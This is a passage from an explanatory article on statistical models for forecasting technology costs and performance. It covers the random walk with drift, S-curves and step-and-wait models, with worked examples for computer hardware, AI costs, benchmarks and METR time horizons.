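The central forecast is a median, so the cost is equally likely to end up above or below it. The mean is higher because the range is symmetrical in logarithms but not in dollars. An outcome ten times the median raises the mean much more than an outcome one-tenth of the median lowers it.

### When one year's shock carries into the next

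The formula so far assumes that a good year reveals nothing about the next one, but cost changes tend to persist. One reason is purely arithmetical. Many of the records are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk within each year produces correlated changes even if the underlying shocks are independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over:

yearly change = drift + this year's shock + θ × last year's shock

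With θ at zero, this is the original model. With θ at 0.63, the value they prefer, neighbouring yearly changes have a correlation of about 0.45. A shock that adds 0.10 to log cost this year adds another 0.063 next year, so its lasting effect is 0.163. The normalised squared error becomes:

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

At long leads, this is nearly twice the uncorrelated value. The central forecast stays the same because the method keeps the simple estimate of drift and uses θ only to set the width of the range. Using θ in the central forecast as well improved accuracy by only a few per cent.

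They estimated θ in two ways. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave 0.25, excluding eight whose estimates had gone to the extremes of 1 or −1. Choosing the value that best reproduced the size of the hindcast errors gave 0.63. θ is hard to estimate from short series, which could explain the gap. Or the higher value may also absorb errors from other causes, such as drifts that change over time. In that case, 0.63 would still be useful for setting the width of a forecast range, but less informative about how shocks behave.

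### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond could make 8,212 hindcasts for the 53 of their 66 technologies that had clearly improved, and 6,391 of these extended no more than 20 years ahead. They based each hindcast on only five yearly changes, fewer than they would use for a real forecast, because a short window leaves more years to forecast.

They adjusted each error for volatility and also divided it by the growth in error that the formula predicts for a forecast that far ahead. After this rescaling, the errors of a two-year forecast for polystyrene and a fifteen-year forecast for transistors should follow the same Student t distribution. To judge how close the match should be, they simulated thousands of datasets with the same number of technologies and the same lengths of record, and ran the same hindcasts on each.

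The forecast errors grew with the lead roughly as the formula predicts. Without correlated shocks, the formula gave the right pattern but only about half the observed squared error. With θ at 0.63, it matched well at nearly every lead, though the real errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than predicted. The rescaled errors also approximately followed the expected Student t distribution. With θ at 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets, depending on the measure, departed further from the Student t curve than the real one did. With θ at 0.25, at most about 1% did, and with θ at zero the mismatch was even worse.

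This success is partly to be expected, because the value of θ, 0.63, was chosen to fit the same errors. But θ is a single number that mostly moves the whole error curve up or down, so adjusting it could not have produced a good match at 20 different leads if real errors had grown in some other way.

Increasing the window from 4 to 16 past changes reduced forecast errors about as much as it should if drift were constant. If drifts had varied a lot, the older data would have been misleading and the longer window would have helped less. On the other hand, forecasts many years ahead tended to be too optimistic about progress. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. There was evidence of it beyond that, but from far fewer technologies.

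### Ten-year forecasts for computing hardware

For transistors, the 37 yearly changes in the full record give a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Over ten years, the log cost should fall by 5, a median fall of about 150-fold. The normalised squared error is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7, so the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.24 × √12.7, or 0.86. The 95% range extends 2.03 standard deviations, or 1.74, either side of the median log cost. Since e^1.74 is about 5.7, the cost could be 5.7 times higher or lower than the median forecast, giving a range from a 26-fold fall to an 840-fold fall.

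Correlated shocks raise the normalised squared error from 12.7 to 22.9 and widen the range to about a factor of ten in either direction. The table shows the same calculation for DRAM (the main memory chips in computers) and hard disks, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates for each.

| | Transistors | DRAM | Hard disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| Volatility | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
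| Past yearly changes | 37 | 36 | 19 |
| Median fall in cost over ten years | 150-fold | 90-fold | 330-fold |
| 95% range, independent shocks | 26 to 840 | 6 to 1,400 | 24 to 4,600 |
| 95% range, correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) | 14 to 1,500 | 2 to 3,700 | 10 to 11,000 |

The drifts of transistors and DRAM differ by only 0.05, but the range for DRAM is much wider because its volatility is higher. With correlated shocks, the range includes a decade in which the price of memory falls by only a little more than half.

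A short record has a similar effect. If the transistor estimates were based on only five yearly changes, the range with independent shocks would extend about 38-fold either way, from a fourfold fall to a 5,700-fold fall.

### Faster technologies are more volatile

Volatility rises with the rate of improvement. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond fitted the line

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate of improvement

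where the rate of improvement is the drift with its sign reversed. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility (an R² of 0.87). A technology on the line that improves at 0.10 a year has a volatility of about 0.10, while one that improves at 0.50 has a volatility of 0.40. Even the faster one would see its cost rise in about one year in ten.

They had no prior reason to expect this relation and suggest two explanations. Investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, as financial investment does, or faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. If the relation holds, it could help a forecaster who has only three or four measurements, which are too few to estimate volatility. The forecaster would at least have a reason not to assume that a fast-improving technology has low volatility after a few years of steady progress.

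The R² makes the line look better supported than it is, because five of the 53 technologies largely determine the slope. These five (transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) are the only ones that improve faster than 0.12 a year. They also lie some way from the line, in both directions. For transistors, the line predicts a volatility of 0.40, but the actual value is 0.24. For DNA sequencing, it predicts 0.66, but the actual value is 0.83. A second fit, using logarithms of both quantities, has an R² of 0.73.

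The choice of technologies probably also strengthens the relation. A slow technology with large swings is unlikely to show a statistically significant improvement, so the selection rule tends to remove it. US corn, for example, was among the 13 technologies that were dropped. Its rate of improvement was 0.02 and its volatility was 0.17, about five times the line's value for that rate.

### The falling cost of AI

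AI costs have fallen much faster than any of these. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and found the cheapest way to reach particular scores at different dates over three years. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. Coarser evidence suggests that costs have fallen at the overall pace since November 2021.

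In the random walk model, AI's 13-fold yearly fall in cost is a drift of −2.56. The fastest technology in Farmer and Lafond's data is DNA sequencing, with a drift of −0.84, or a 2.3-fold yearly fall. AI's drift is three times as large, so their data contain no direct evidence of how volatile such a technology should be. Extending the fitted line that far gives a volatility of 2.0, while the logarithmic fit gives 1.0. Counting only future shocks, the 95% range for next year's change in cost would run from a near quadrupling to a 600-fold fall under the linear fit, and from a 1.8-fold to a 92-fold fall under the logarithmic fit. A forecaster would need AI's own record to choose between the fits, and that record covers only a few years.

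The Epoch series also measures something less uniform than a transistor, which is much the same product from year to year, because the cheapest way to score 75% on a science test may be a completely different model a few months later. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall in price, since Epoch's trend of 49% a year in hardware price-performance is a drift of about 0.40, less than a sixth of 2.56. The rest must come from other sources, such as more efficient models or lower profit margins. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected in the comments that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so part of the fall may be a subsidy from investors instead of an improvement in technology.

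A constant drift also fits these data poorly, because the cost of achieving a given score falls more slowly as time passes after AI first reaches it. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. In one of their examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, which is close to the early rate and far above the average. For a score that AI first reached two years ago, the average rate implies that the cost will fall another 169-fold over the next two years, while the rate for its age implies a fall of at most 22-fold, if the slowdown doesn't reverse.

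Other measurements differ on how unusual AI is. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates of the price decline, from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance. Even a threefold annual decline is faster than that of DNA sequencing. But Zhu's quality-adjusted price index, which covers 2025 to 2026, fell by only 0.73 a year, which would place it between hard disks and DNA sequencing. Zhu estimated it from about 21,000 posted prices for models from 86 providers, so it tracks the wider market, whereas Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Buyers who switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears should see their costs fall faster than prices in the market as a whole.

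### What the pooled errors represent

Farmer and Lafond had to assume that one kind of random process describes every technology, with only the drift and volatility differing. Little of the evidence for this comes from hardware. They classify only four of the 53 technologies as computing or electronic hardware, and 39 as chemicals. The four hardware series supply about 1,160 of the 8,212 hindcasts (14%), while the price of US milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 2,701 (about a third).

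The growth of forecast errors does not depend on the milk record. Giving every technology equal weight did not materially change the results, and neither did removing half of the technologies at random, in 10,000 trials. But most of the records would still be for chemicals under either check, so a process peculiar to chips could go unnoticed.

Those checks also left out the 13 dropped technologies, including crude oil, whose cost drifted slightly upward, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose at 0.13 a year. Leaving them out probably makes the hindcasts look more accurate than a forecaster's results would have been, because the rule tends to remove technologies that improved for a while and then stopped. None of the 13 is computing hardware, so this choice doesn't directly affect the hardware forecasts above, but a new kind of chip could turn out to be a technology that the rule would drop.

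### Breaks in trend

The model has no term for a lasting change in drift. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of their series contain such breaks, but argue that the hindcast errors already include the effects. On their evidence, breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. A forecaster who uses the pooled errors therefore allows for breaks of the size and frequency found in those 53 records.

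For memory prices after 2010, the range for correlated shocks would have covered the slowdown, but the median forecast would have been badly wrong. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price of DRAM fell tenfold every five years on average from 1957 to 2020, but from 2010 it fell at a rate that would take about 14 years to produce a tenfold drop. A forecaster in 2010 who used the DRAM drift and volatility in the table above would have given a median forecast of a 90-fold fall by 2020, while the slower rate produces only about a fivefold fall. That is just outside the 95% range for independent shocks, which starts at a sixfold fall, but inside the range for correlated shocks.

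The price per gigabyte of hard disks had fallen tenfold every 4.6 years over three decades, but AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* found no substantial fall between 2011 and 2015. With the table's estimates for hard disks, the median four-year forecast is a tenfold fall. Even with correlated shocks, the smallest fall in the forecast's 95% range is about 1.5-fold, so an unchanged price lies outside it. This test is somewhat unfair to the model because it uses a period chosen for being flat. Across many technologies and starting dates, some four-year changes will fall outside a 95% range even if the model is correct.

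The recent memory shortage is much harder to attribute to chance. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports estimates that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, on about 4% more shipments. Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose about 4.5-fold, although some of that could reflect a shift towards more expensive memory. The model would have forecast a 36% fall. On a log scale, the gap between the forecast and the outcome is about five times DRAM's yearly volatility, which would almost never happen if shocks were normally distributed. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such extreme shocks in their data.

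The model also compares poorly with actual prices over a longer period. In August 2026, TechSpot reported on charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire showing that memory prices per unit had returned to 2007 levels. If so, prices did not fall overall in those 19 years, whereas a forecaster in 2007 with the same DRAM estimates would have expected a fall of about 5,000-fold. Even the smallest fall in the 95% range with correlated shocks would have been about 18-fold.

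These figures are prices, and a shortage can raise a chip's price without raising its production cost. The random walk treats the surge as permanent whatever its cause and forecasts from the new, higher price, whereas a regression on the date would forecast a return towards the old trend. If manufacturers add enough capacity to end the shortage, the regression may predict memory prices better, even though the random walk was more accurate on average across the 53 technologies.

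## The view that progress levels off

Memory prices fell much more slowly after 2010 than the random walk's median forecast, and that model has no term for a lasting slowdown. On the second view, forecasters should expect such slowdowns because every technology has a ceiling, and its performance follows an S-curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens.

One reason to expect a ceiling is physical. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, note that the ultimate limits on computation are many orders of magnitude beyond current chips, but heat is a much nearer constraint and sometimes forces designers to keep parts of a chip switched off while the rest runs. Returns to effort can also diminish. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. Finally, engineers and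 investors may move to a successor technology, in which case the old one stops improving even if it is far from any physical limit.

### Four S-curves

In the formulas below, Y is the level in year t, L is the ceiling, and t₀ moves the curve earlier or later. The growth rate corresponds to drift, but it falls as the level rises.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate at level Y | Level at which Y rises fastest |
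|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | k(1 − Y/L) | 50% of the ceiling |
| Gompertz | Y = L × e^(−e^(−k(t − t₀))) | k × ln(L/Y) | 37% |
| Bertalanffy–Richards | Y = L / (1 + e^(−βk(t − t₀)))^(1/β) | k(1 − (Y/L)^β) | 46% if β = 2/3 |
| Bass | yearly increase in Y = (p + qY/L)(L − Y) | (p + qY/L)(L/Y − 1) | just under 50% if p is small |

In the logistic curve, k is the initial growth rate, and the growth rate falls to half of k when the level reaches half the ceiling. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve adds a shape parameter, β. It is the same as the logistic curve when β is 1, and a lower β makes growth slow earlier. For example, at a quarter of the ceiling, the logistic curve still grows at 75% of its initial rate, but a Bertalanffy–Richards curve with β at 2/3 grows at only 60%.

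The growth rate of a Gompertz curve falls by the same percentage every year from the start, so the curve has no initial exponential phase. The parameter k sets how quickly the rate falls. The Bass curve describes the spread of a product among L potential buyers, where p is the rate at which people buy because of outside influences such as advertising, and q is the strength of imitation. Forecasters have also fitted the Bass curve to performance data, where p and q have no such natural meaning.

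### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Suppose a technology follows a logistic curve and has reached a level of 5. It is growing at 95% of its initial rate if the ceiling is 100, and at 99.5% if the ceiling is 1,000. With k at 0.40, those rates are 0.380 and 0.398 a year, a difference of 0.018. Farmer and Lafond's data suggest that a technology improving this fast has a volatility of about 0.3, so a forecaster would need roughly a thousand yearly changes near this level for the difference to reach two standard errors.

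The forecasts nevertheless diverge greatly:

| Years after reaching 5 | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 36 | 37 |
| 10 | 74 | 215 | 273 |
| 20 | 99 | 937 | 14,900 |

Even after another five years, the technology with a ceiling of 1,000 would be almost indistinguishable from one with no ceiling at all.

Wagenvoort's Oxford thesis shows that standard fits, besides being imprecise, tend to put the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 logistic curves with a known ceiling, an initial growth rate of 0.3 and modest noise, then fitted each one to 50 yearly observations. When those observations ended at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was only 0.4 times the true value. The fit also put the curve's midpoint about seven years away, when it was really ten. Forecasts from such fits follow the true curve until it reaches about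 20% of its ceiling, then fall below the curve.

That result comes from a fitting method that makes the right assumptions about the noise. Ordinary non-linear least squares, the usual method, had a better median estimate, at 0.7 times the true ceiling, but was far less reliable, with the middle half of its estimates ranging from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The bias in the main simulations lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. It also appeared with other kinds of noise and with Gompertz curves, although it faded earlier in some of these cases. Estimates of the growth rate and the noise level were about right even from early data.

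Wagenvoort uses those two reliable estimates to correct the ceiling:

1. Fit the S-curve to the real data.
2. Simulate many curves with the fitted growth rate and noise, but with a known ceiling.
3. Fit those curves at different stages of growth, and record how far the estimated ceiling falls short at each stage.
4. Find the stage that best matches the real data, using the estimated time to the midpoint, and divide the first estimate of the ceiling by the average shortfall ratio at that stage.

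If the first estimate of the ceiling is 2,000 and fits at that stage average 0.4 times the true ceiling, dividing by 0.4 gives a corrected estimate of 5,000. In simulations ending at 5% of the ceiling, this correction moved the median estimate to about the true value, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true value.

The correction performed worse when Wagenvoort doubled the noise from 0.1 to 0.2. Wagenvoort then applied it to noisier data on solar capacity (estimated noise of 0.52) and electric-vehicle sales (15 observations, noise of 0.42), presenting those forecasts as illustrations of the method. The procedure can't test whether a technology follows an S-curve, so a forecaster has to assume that it does.

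### Pooling 120 records of adoption

A later chapter of the thesis, written with Lafond and Farmer among others, uses data on other technologies to make up for the missing information. Wagenvoort and co-authors collected 1,362 series and kept 120, from canals to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. After rescaling each series for its own ceiling, timing and growth rate, they found that a single Bertalanffy–Richards curve with β = 2/3 explained 93% of the variation.

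These records measure how much people use a technology, not how well it performs. Adoption slows partly because a market runs out of new buyers, a limit that does not apply to a chip's speed. The value of 2/3 and the accuracy of the hindcasts below are therefore evidence about how technologies spread, and may not apply to how they improve. The simulations of the biased ceiling are more general, because they concern fitting an S-curve to part of its course, whatever the curve measures.

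The forecasting method fully pools the shape of the curve and how far one year's shock carries into the next. Each technology keeps its own ceiling, timing, growth rate and noise. The forecast starts from broad probability distributions for these four quantities and updates them with the technology's data. The starting distribution for the ceiling peaks at 36 times the current level, which helps counter the tendency of early fits to level off too soon.

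For the hindcasts, Wagenvoort used only the data up to the point where a technology reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its ceiling. The table shows the median errors, averaged in logarithms over later stages of growth and then converted into factors. A factor of 2 means the typical forecast was half or double the actual value.

| Data end at | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
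| 5% of the ceiling | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The thesis describes its forecasts from 5% as typically within a factor of two, but the average error in its own results is a factor of about 2.5. That is still good for forecasts that sometimes reach decades ahead.

Wagenvoort prefers the Bertalanffy–Richards curve even though the Gompertz curve had smaller errors in three of the four rows. In forecasts from the 5% point of a technology's growth, the Gompertz curve was typically 47% too low and the Bertalanffy–Richards curve 7% too low. The Gompertz probability ranges were also much too narrow. The case for Bertalanffy–Richards is weaker later in a technology's growth. In forecasts from the 50% point, it was about 35% too high, while the Gompertz curve was about 13% too high.

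The Bertalanffy–Richards ranges were fairly well calibrated, though somewhat overconfident about high outcomes. Wagenvoort widened them to compensate, choosing the amount from the same 120 technologies. Leaving out any one technology hardly changed that amount. The shape of the curve also came from the full records, including the years withheld from the hindcasts. A more serious limitation is that every technology in the sample succeeded and matured, and a forecaster looking at a new technology doesn't know whether it will do either.

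The method can at least show when the data barely constrain the ceiling. Wagenvoort estimates that wind power is at 12–63% of its eventual level, while solar power, which is still growing almost exponentially, could be at 0.3–14%. The 90% range for 2050 is 4 to 17 petawatt-hours a year for wind, about a factor of four, and 13 to 470 for solar, a factor of 36.

### How successive S-curves can look exponential

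A field can keep improving even if each technology in it levels off. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computing as many S-curves added together, each from a different innovation.

For example, suppose three generations of a technology follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, midpoints in years 5, 15 and 25, and a k of 0.8. The total is about 5 in year 5, 60 in year 15 and 610 in year 25, so it grows roughly tenfold every ten years. The trend shows no sign of slowing in year 25, but if no fourth generation arrives, the total can never exceed 1,110, less than double its level that year.

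Burg and Ausubel looked for this pattern in the number of transistors per square millimetre on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013, using the densest chip of each year. They identified six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They compared the fits using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. An exponential with one change of rate scored −26, a sum of two logistic curves scored −40, and the six waves scored −46.

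This is good evidence against a smooth exponential with independent errors around it. It is weaker evidence against the random walk with drift, which Burg and Ausubel did not test. They object that density stays above or below the exponential for years at a time, but a random walk also does this, because its shocks last. Their procedure also searched specifically for steep growth followed by several flat years, so it would tend to find waves in an uneven series. They then fit one large S-curve through the six waves, which suggests that density will level off after one or two more, but they call this step speculative.

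The exponential has done well in a direct forecasting test. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2019 study that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the counts up to 2018. The counts for every later chip fell inside the prediction intervals. However, the study did not fit an S-curve to the same data, and four years is a short test. If the doubling time had lengthened from two years to four in 2014, the 2018 count would have been half the forecast, and a wide interval could include that.

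Transistor counts can also keep rising after growth in density slows, because manufacturers can make bigger chips. In Burg and Ausubel's data, the doubling time since the early 1970s was about 25 months for transistors per chip but 33 months for transistors per square millimetre. A forecaster could therefore find a slowdown in one series and miss it in the other.

S-curves have a mixed record in the other tests that Tsai and colleagues review. For passenger aircraft and concrete skyscrapers, both the logistic curve and Moore's law did worse than a model that links a technology's progress to that of its components. The Gompertz and Bass curves did worse than a simple time-series method on the efficiency of white organic LEDs, though there were only four years of data to fit. Some S-curves did better than the alternatives, but mainly in forecasts of patent counts, which measure inventive activity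 more than performance. In Sood and colleagues' comparison on 25 technologies, the pooled S-curves did worse than a model in which progress comes in sudden steps.

### Tests that run out of room

AI benchmark scores have a ceiling of 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted logistic curves, Gompertz curves and straight lines to the best score so far on five benchmarks. Lower fit scores are better, and differences of less than about 2 mean little.

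| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Ceiling of the best S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | line preferred |
| MATH (mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | line preferred |

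The data clearly favour an S-curve on GPQA Diamond and a straight line on MATH, but the other three comparisons are close. The data can't distinguish the logistic from the Gompertz on any of the five benchmarks, which is unsurprising because each S-curve has four parameters and there are at most ten points. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is above 100%, which is impossible, and the straight lines would also pass 100% if extended far enough.

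A benchmark score can level off while ability keeps rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats the score as a logistic function of capability, so if capability rises at a constant rate, the score on each benchmark follows a logistic curve over time. At the paper's estimate of 0.55 capability units a year, the score on a benchmark with a slope of 2 would climb from 10% to 90% in four years and then flatten, even though capability was still rising at the same rate. A score can also stop short of 100% for reasons unrelated to ability. If 6% of a test's official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 94%.

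Krakauer calls a benchmark saturated when the scores of models from the same period hardly differ. This depends on the test as well as on the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that the most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of questions, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Keeping the questions private did not systematically reduce saturation once the analysis accounted for age.

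The effect of test size comes partly from sampling error. A model with a true success rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points on a test of 100 questions, but only 0.3 points on one of 10,000. The smaller test could not reliably distinguish this model from one with a true rate of 93%.

To tell whether ability has stopped growing, a forecaster needs tests that still have room for improvement. If scores flatten on old benchmarks while rising on harder ones, the old tests have become too easy. A slowdown in ability is more plausible if scores stall well below the maximum on tests of many difficulties. Linked scales such as Epoch's capability index allow this comparison across many tests, and the index was still reaching new highs in November 2026.

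### An S-curve for the time horizon

METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum, so an S-curve in it would be better evidence that ability is levelling off than an S-curve in a measure that has one. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. It placed the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, on June 6, 2025, whereas METR had placed it far in the future.

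The fit minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm. An error of 12 minutes therefore counts the same whether the true horizon is two hours or 15 minutes. As a result, the latest models largely determine the curve, and early models, which could only do tasks lasting seconds or minutes, have little influence.

Later models have exceeded this forecast. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated inflection with a horizon of a little over two hours, so the forecast implies a ceiling of less than five hours. By November 2026, according to press reports of METR's latest update, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR has changed its set of tasks since the original fit, but the January 2026 change raised GPT-5's estimate by only 55%, far too little to explain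 the gap. In Wagenvoort's simulations, logistic curves fitted to early data tended to put the ceiling too low, which may explain the error.

The paper's second model is harder to rule out. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of base models and one for the gains from training models to reason at length before answering. The inflection point is November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. A product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time. Its growth rate is the sum of the components' growth rates, so it falls as each component saturates. For example, four components that each grow at 0.5 a year give a total growth rate of 2.0, which drops to 1.5 once the first levels off and eventually to zero.

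With a fixed set of components, growth should slow well before it stops. METR's series instead became steeper in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, which fits the paper's account of a new component taking over from an old one. The paper accepts that continued exponential growth is plausible and that data alone can't settle the matter. It argues that growth will end if new breakthroughs stop, but the two fitted curves don't show when the next one will come.

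## The view that progress comes in steps separated by waits

In the third view, the forecast includes the timing of advances. Performance stays level until a better product reaches the market, then jumps, then stays level again. Sood and Tellis reported this pattern in 14 technologies in 2005. As M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) recount in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, the records of those technologies looked more like irregular staircases than single S-curves. With James and Zhu, Sood and Tellis later built a forecasting model on this idea, called Step And Wait, which pools many technologies. It beat the pooled S-curves in the 2012 comparison by Sood and colleagues.

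### How the model works

For each year, Sood and colleagues record the best performance of any commercial product that uses a technology. A step is any rise in that record, however small, and a wait is the time between two steps. The model has one part for the sizes of the steps, in logarithms, and one for the lengths of the waits:

step size = random draw from a gamma distribution with shape M and scale s × a

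wait = random draw from a gamma distribution with shape K and scale w × b

A gamma distribution produces only positive values, and its mean is the shape times the scale. The shape sets how regular the values are. With a shape of 1, a step is no more likely after a long wait than after a short one. With a shape of 4, the standard deviation is half the mean, so steps come at fairly even intervals. All technologies share the same M and K.

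Each technology has its own scales s and w. These are random effects, so the model treats them as draws from distributions common to the whole group. A technology with a small s tends to improve in small steps, and one with a small w tends to have short waits between steps.

The factors a and b are each the exponential of a weighted sum of covariates, such as the number of competing technologies. For example, if a covariate has a weight of −0.1 in the step part, raising it by one unit makes the expected step about 10% smaller. The step part can also depend on the wait before the step, and the wait part on the size of the last step.

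With s, w, a and b fixed, the model is a renewal-reward process. Events arrive after independent random waits, and each event brings a random reward, here the gain in log performance. In the long run, the drift equals the mean step divided by the mean wait. Step And Wait extends this standard process by letting covariates change over time and by linking the technologies through their common distributions. The steps and waits also separate mathematically, so a forecaster can fit one after the other.

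### Predicting the next step and wait

The forecast of the next step combines the technology's own past steps with what the group suggests:

1. The model gives 1/s a gamma distribution with shape α and scale β. Before the technology has taken any steps, the expected value of s is therefore 1/(β(α − 1)).
2. The forecaster divides each past step by its covariate factor a, which adjusts all the steps to the same conditions.
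3. After n steps, 1/s still has a gamma distribution, but the expected value of s is now (1/β + sum of adjusted steps) / (Mn + α − 1).
4. Multiplying this by M and by the covariate factor for the next step gives the expected size of that step.

Rearranging the result shows how it shrinks toward the group:

expected next step = a × [weight × own average + (1 − weight) × group average]

weight = n / (n + c), where c = (α − 1)/M

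A technology's own average is the mean of its adjusted past steps, and the group average is M/(β(α − 1)). In effect, the group average counts as much as c extra steps. c is high if technologies resemble one another, and low if each technology's steps are so regular that a few are enough to estimate their typical size. The weight has the same form as in the partial pooling of drifts, with steps in place of yearly changes.

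Suppose c is 2, the group's average step is 0.30, the technology's own steps have averaged 0.60, and the covariate factor is 1. These numbers are invented.

| Past steps | Weight on own record | Expected next step | Gain in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 77% |

The same formula gives the expected wait when K replaces M and α and β take the wait part's own values. Adding this wait to the date of the last step gives the date of the next one, and repeating the procedure forecasts a series of steps.

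The first row of the table is the forecast for a technology with no history. Its weight is zero, so the forecast is the group average times the covariate factor. If the group's average wait is four years and conditions lengthen the new technology's waits by half, the forecast is six years until the first step. Separately fitted curves can't produce this forecast because there is no data to fit them to.

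The formula for expected waits uses only completed waits, so it leaves out the current one. If a technology's expected wait is five years and it has gone eight years without a step, the formula places the next step three years in the past. The long wait is evidence that the technology has slowed down, but it doesn't affect the estimate until the next step occurs.

### Magnetic storage as an example

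For magnetic storage, Sood and colleagues estimate a mean step of 0.35 in log density and a mean wait of 1.25 years. A step of that size multiplies density by 1.42. Five years allows four such steps, which add 1.40 to log density, or about fourfold growth. The table compares this staircase with a smooth exponential that has the same drift, 0.35/1.25 = 0.28 a year.

| Years after the last step | Steps taken | Staircase | Smooth exponential |
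|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The two forecasts differ by a quarter or less, because magnetic storage improves in small, frequent steps. Incandescent lamps improve by a step of 0.11 every 19.7 years, so about three in four five-year tests would contain no step.

Sood and colleagues forecast a single path, but a renewal-reward process also implies a spread around it. If steps and waits are independent, a standard result gives the approximate volatility over long leads:

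volatility² = (mean step² / mean wait) × (1/M + 1/K)

The volatility for magnetic storage would be 0.44 with both shapes at 1 and 0.22 with both at 4. More regular steps therefore make the forecast range much narrower without changing the drift.

When the forecast lead covers many waits, the sum of the steps also becomes approximately normal, and the process behaves much like the random walk with drift. The choice between the two models therefore makes little difference to a 20-year forecast for magnetic storage. It matters more when the lead is short compared with the typical wait.

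### The forecasting contest

Sood and colleagues tested the model on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. Their data covered 804 technology-years, 89% of the total span. They treated performance as flat during a gap in the record only if a later source confirmed it. They held out the last five years, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them from the earlier data.

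Sood and colleagues also pooled data across technologies when fitting the competing exponential, logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves. They drew each technology's parameters from common normal distributions, and in a second version multiplied each curve by a covariate factor. They shifted every curve to pass through the last training point, which generally improved accuracy. Fitting each technology separately generally did worse than pooling.

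Two other competing models also represented progress as steps. The Gupta model comes from research on shopping, where it predicts how long a household waits before buying again and how much it buys. The Tobit II model estimates the chance of a step each year and the size of that step. The simplest competing model predicted no change.

The table gives the median error across the 25 technologies. Errors are in natural logarithms, so 0.20 means a forecast was typically off by about 22%.

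| Model | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | none |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Step And Wait has the lowest median error in both columns. However, the no-change forecast beats all the remaining methods, with or without covariates, so many of these technologies must have improved little in the test period. Such a test favors a method that often predicts no step. In 2005 and 2006, the median error of Step And Wait with covariates was zero, so for at least half of the technologies it forecast no change and none happened.

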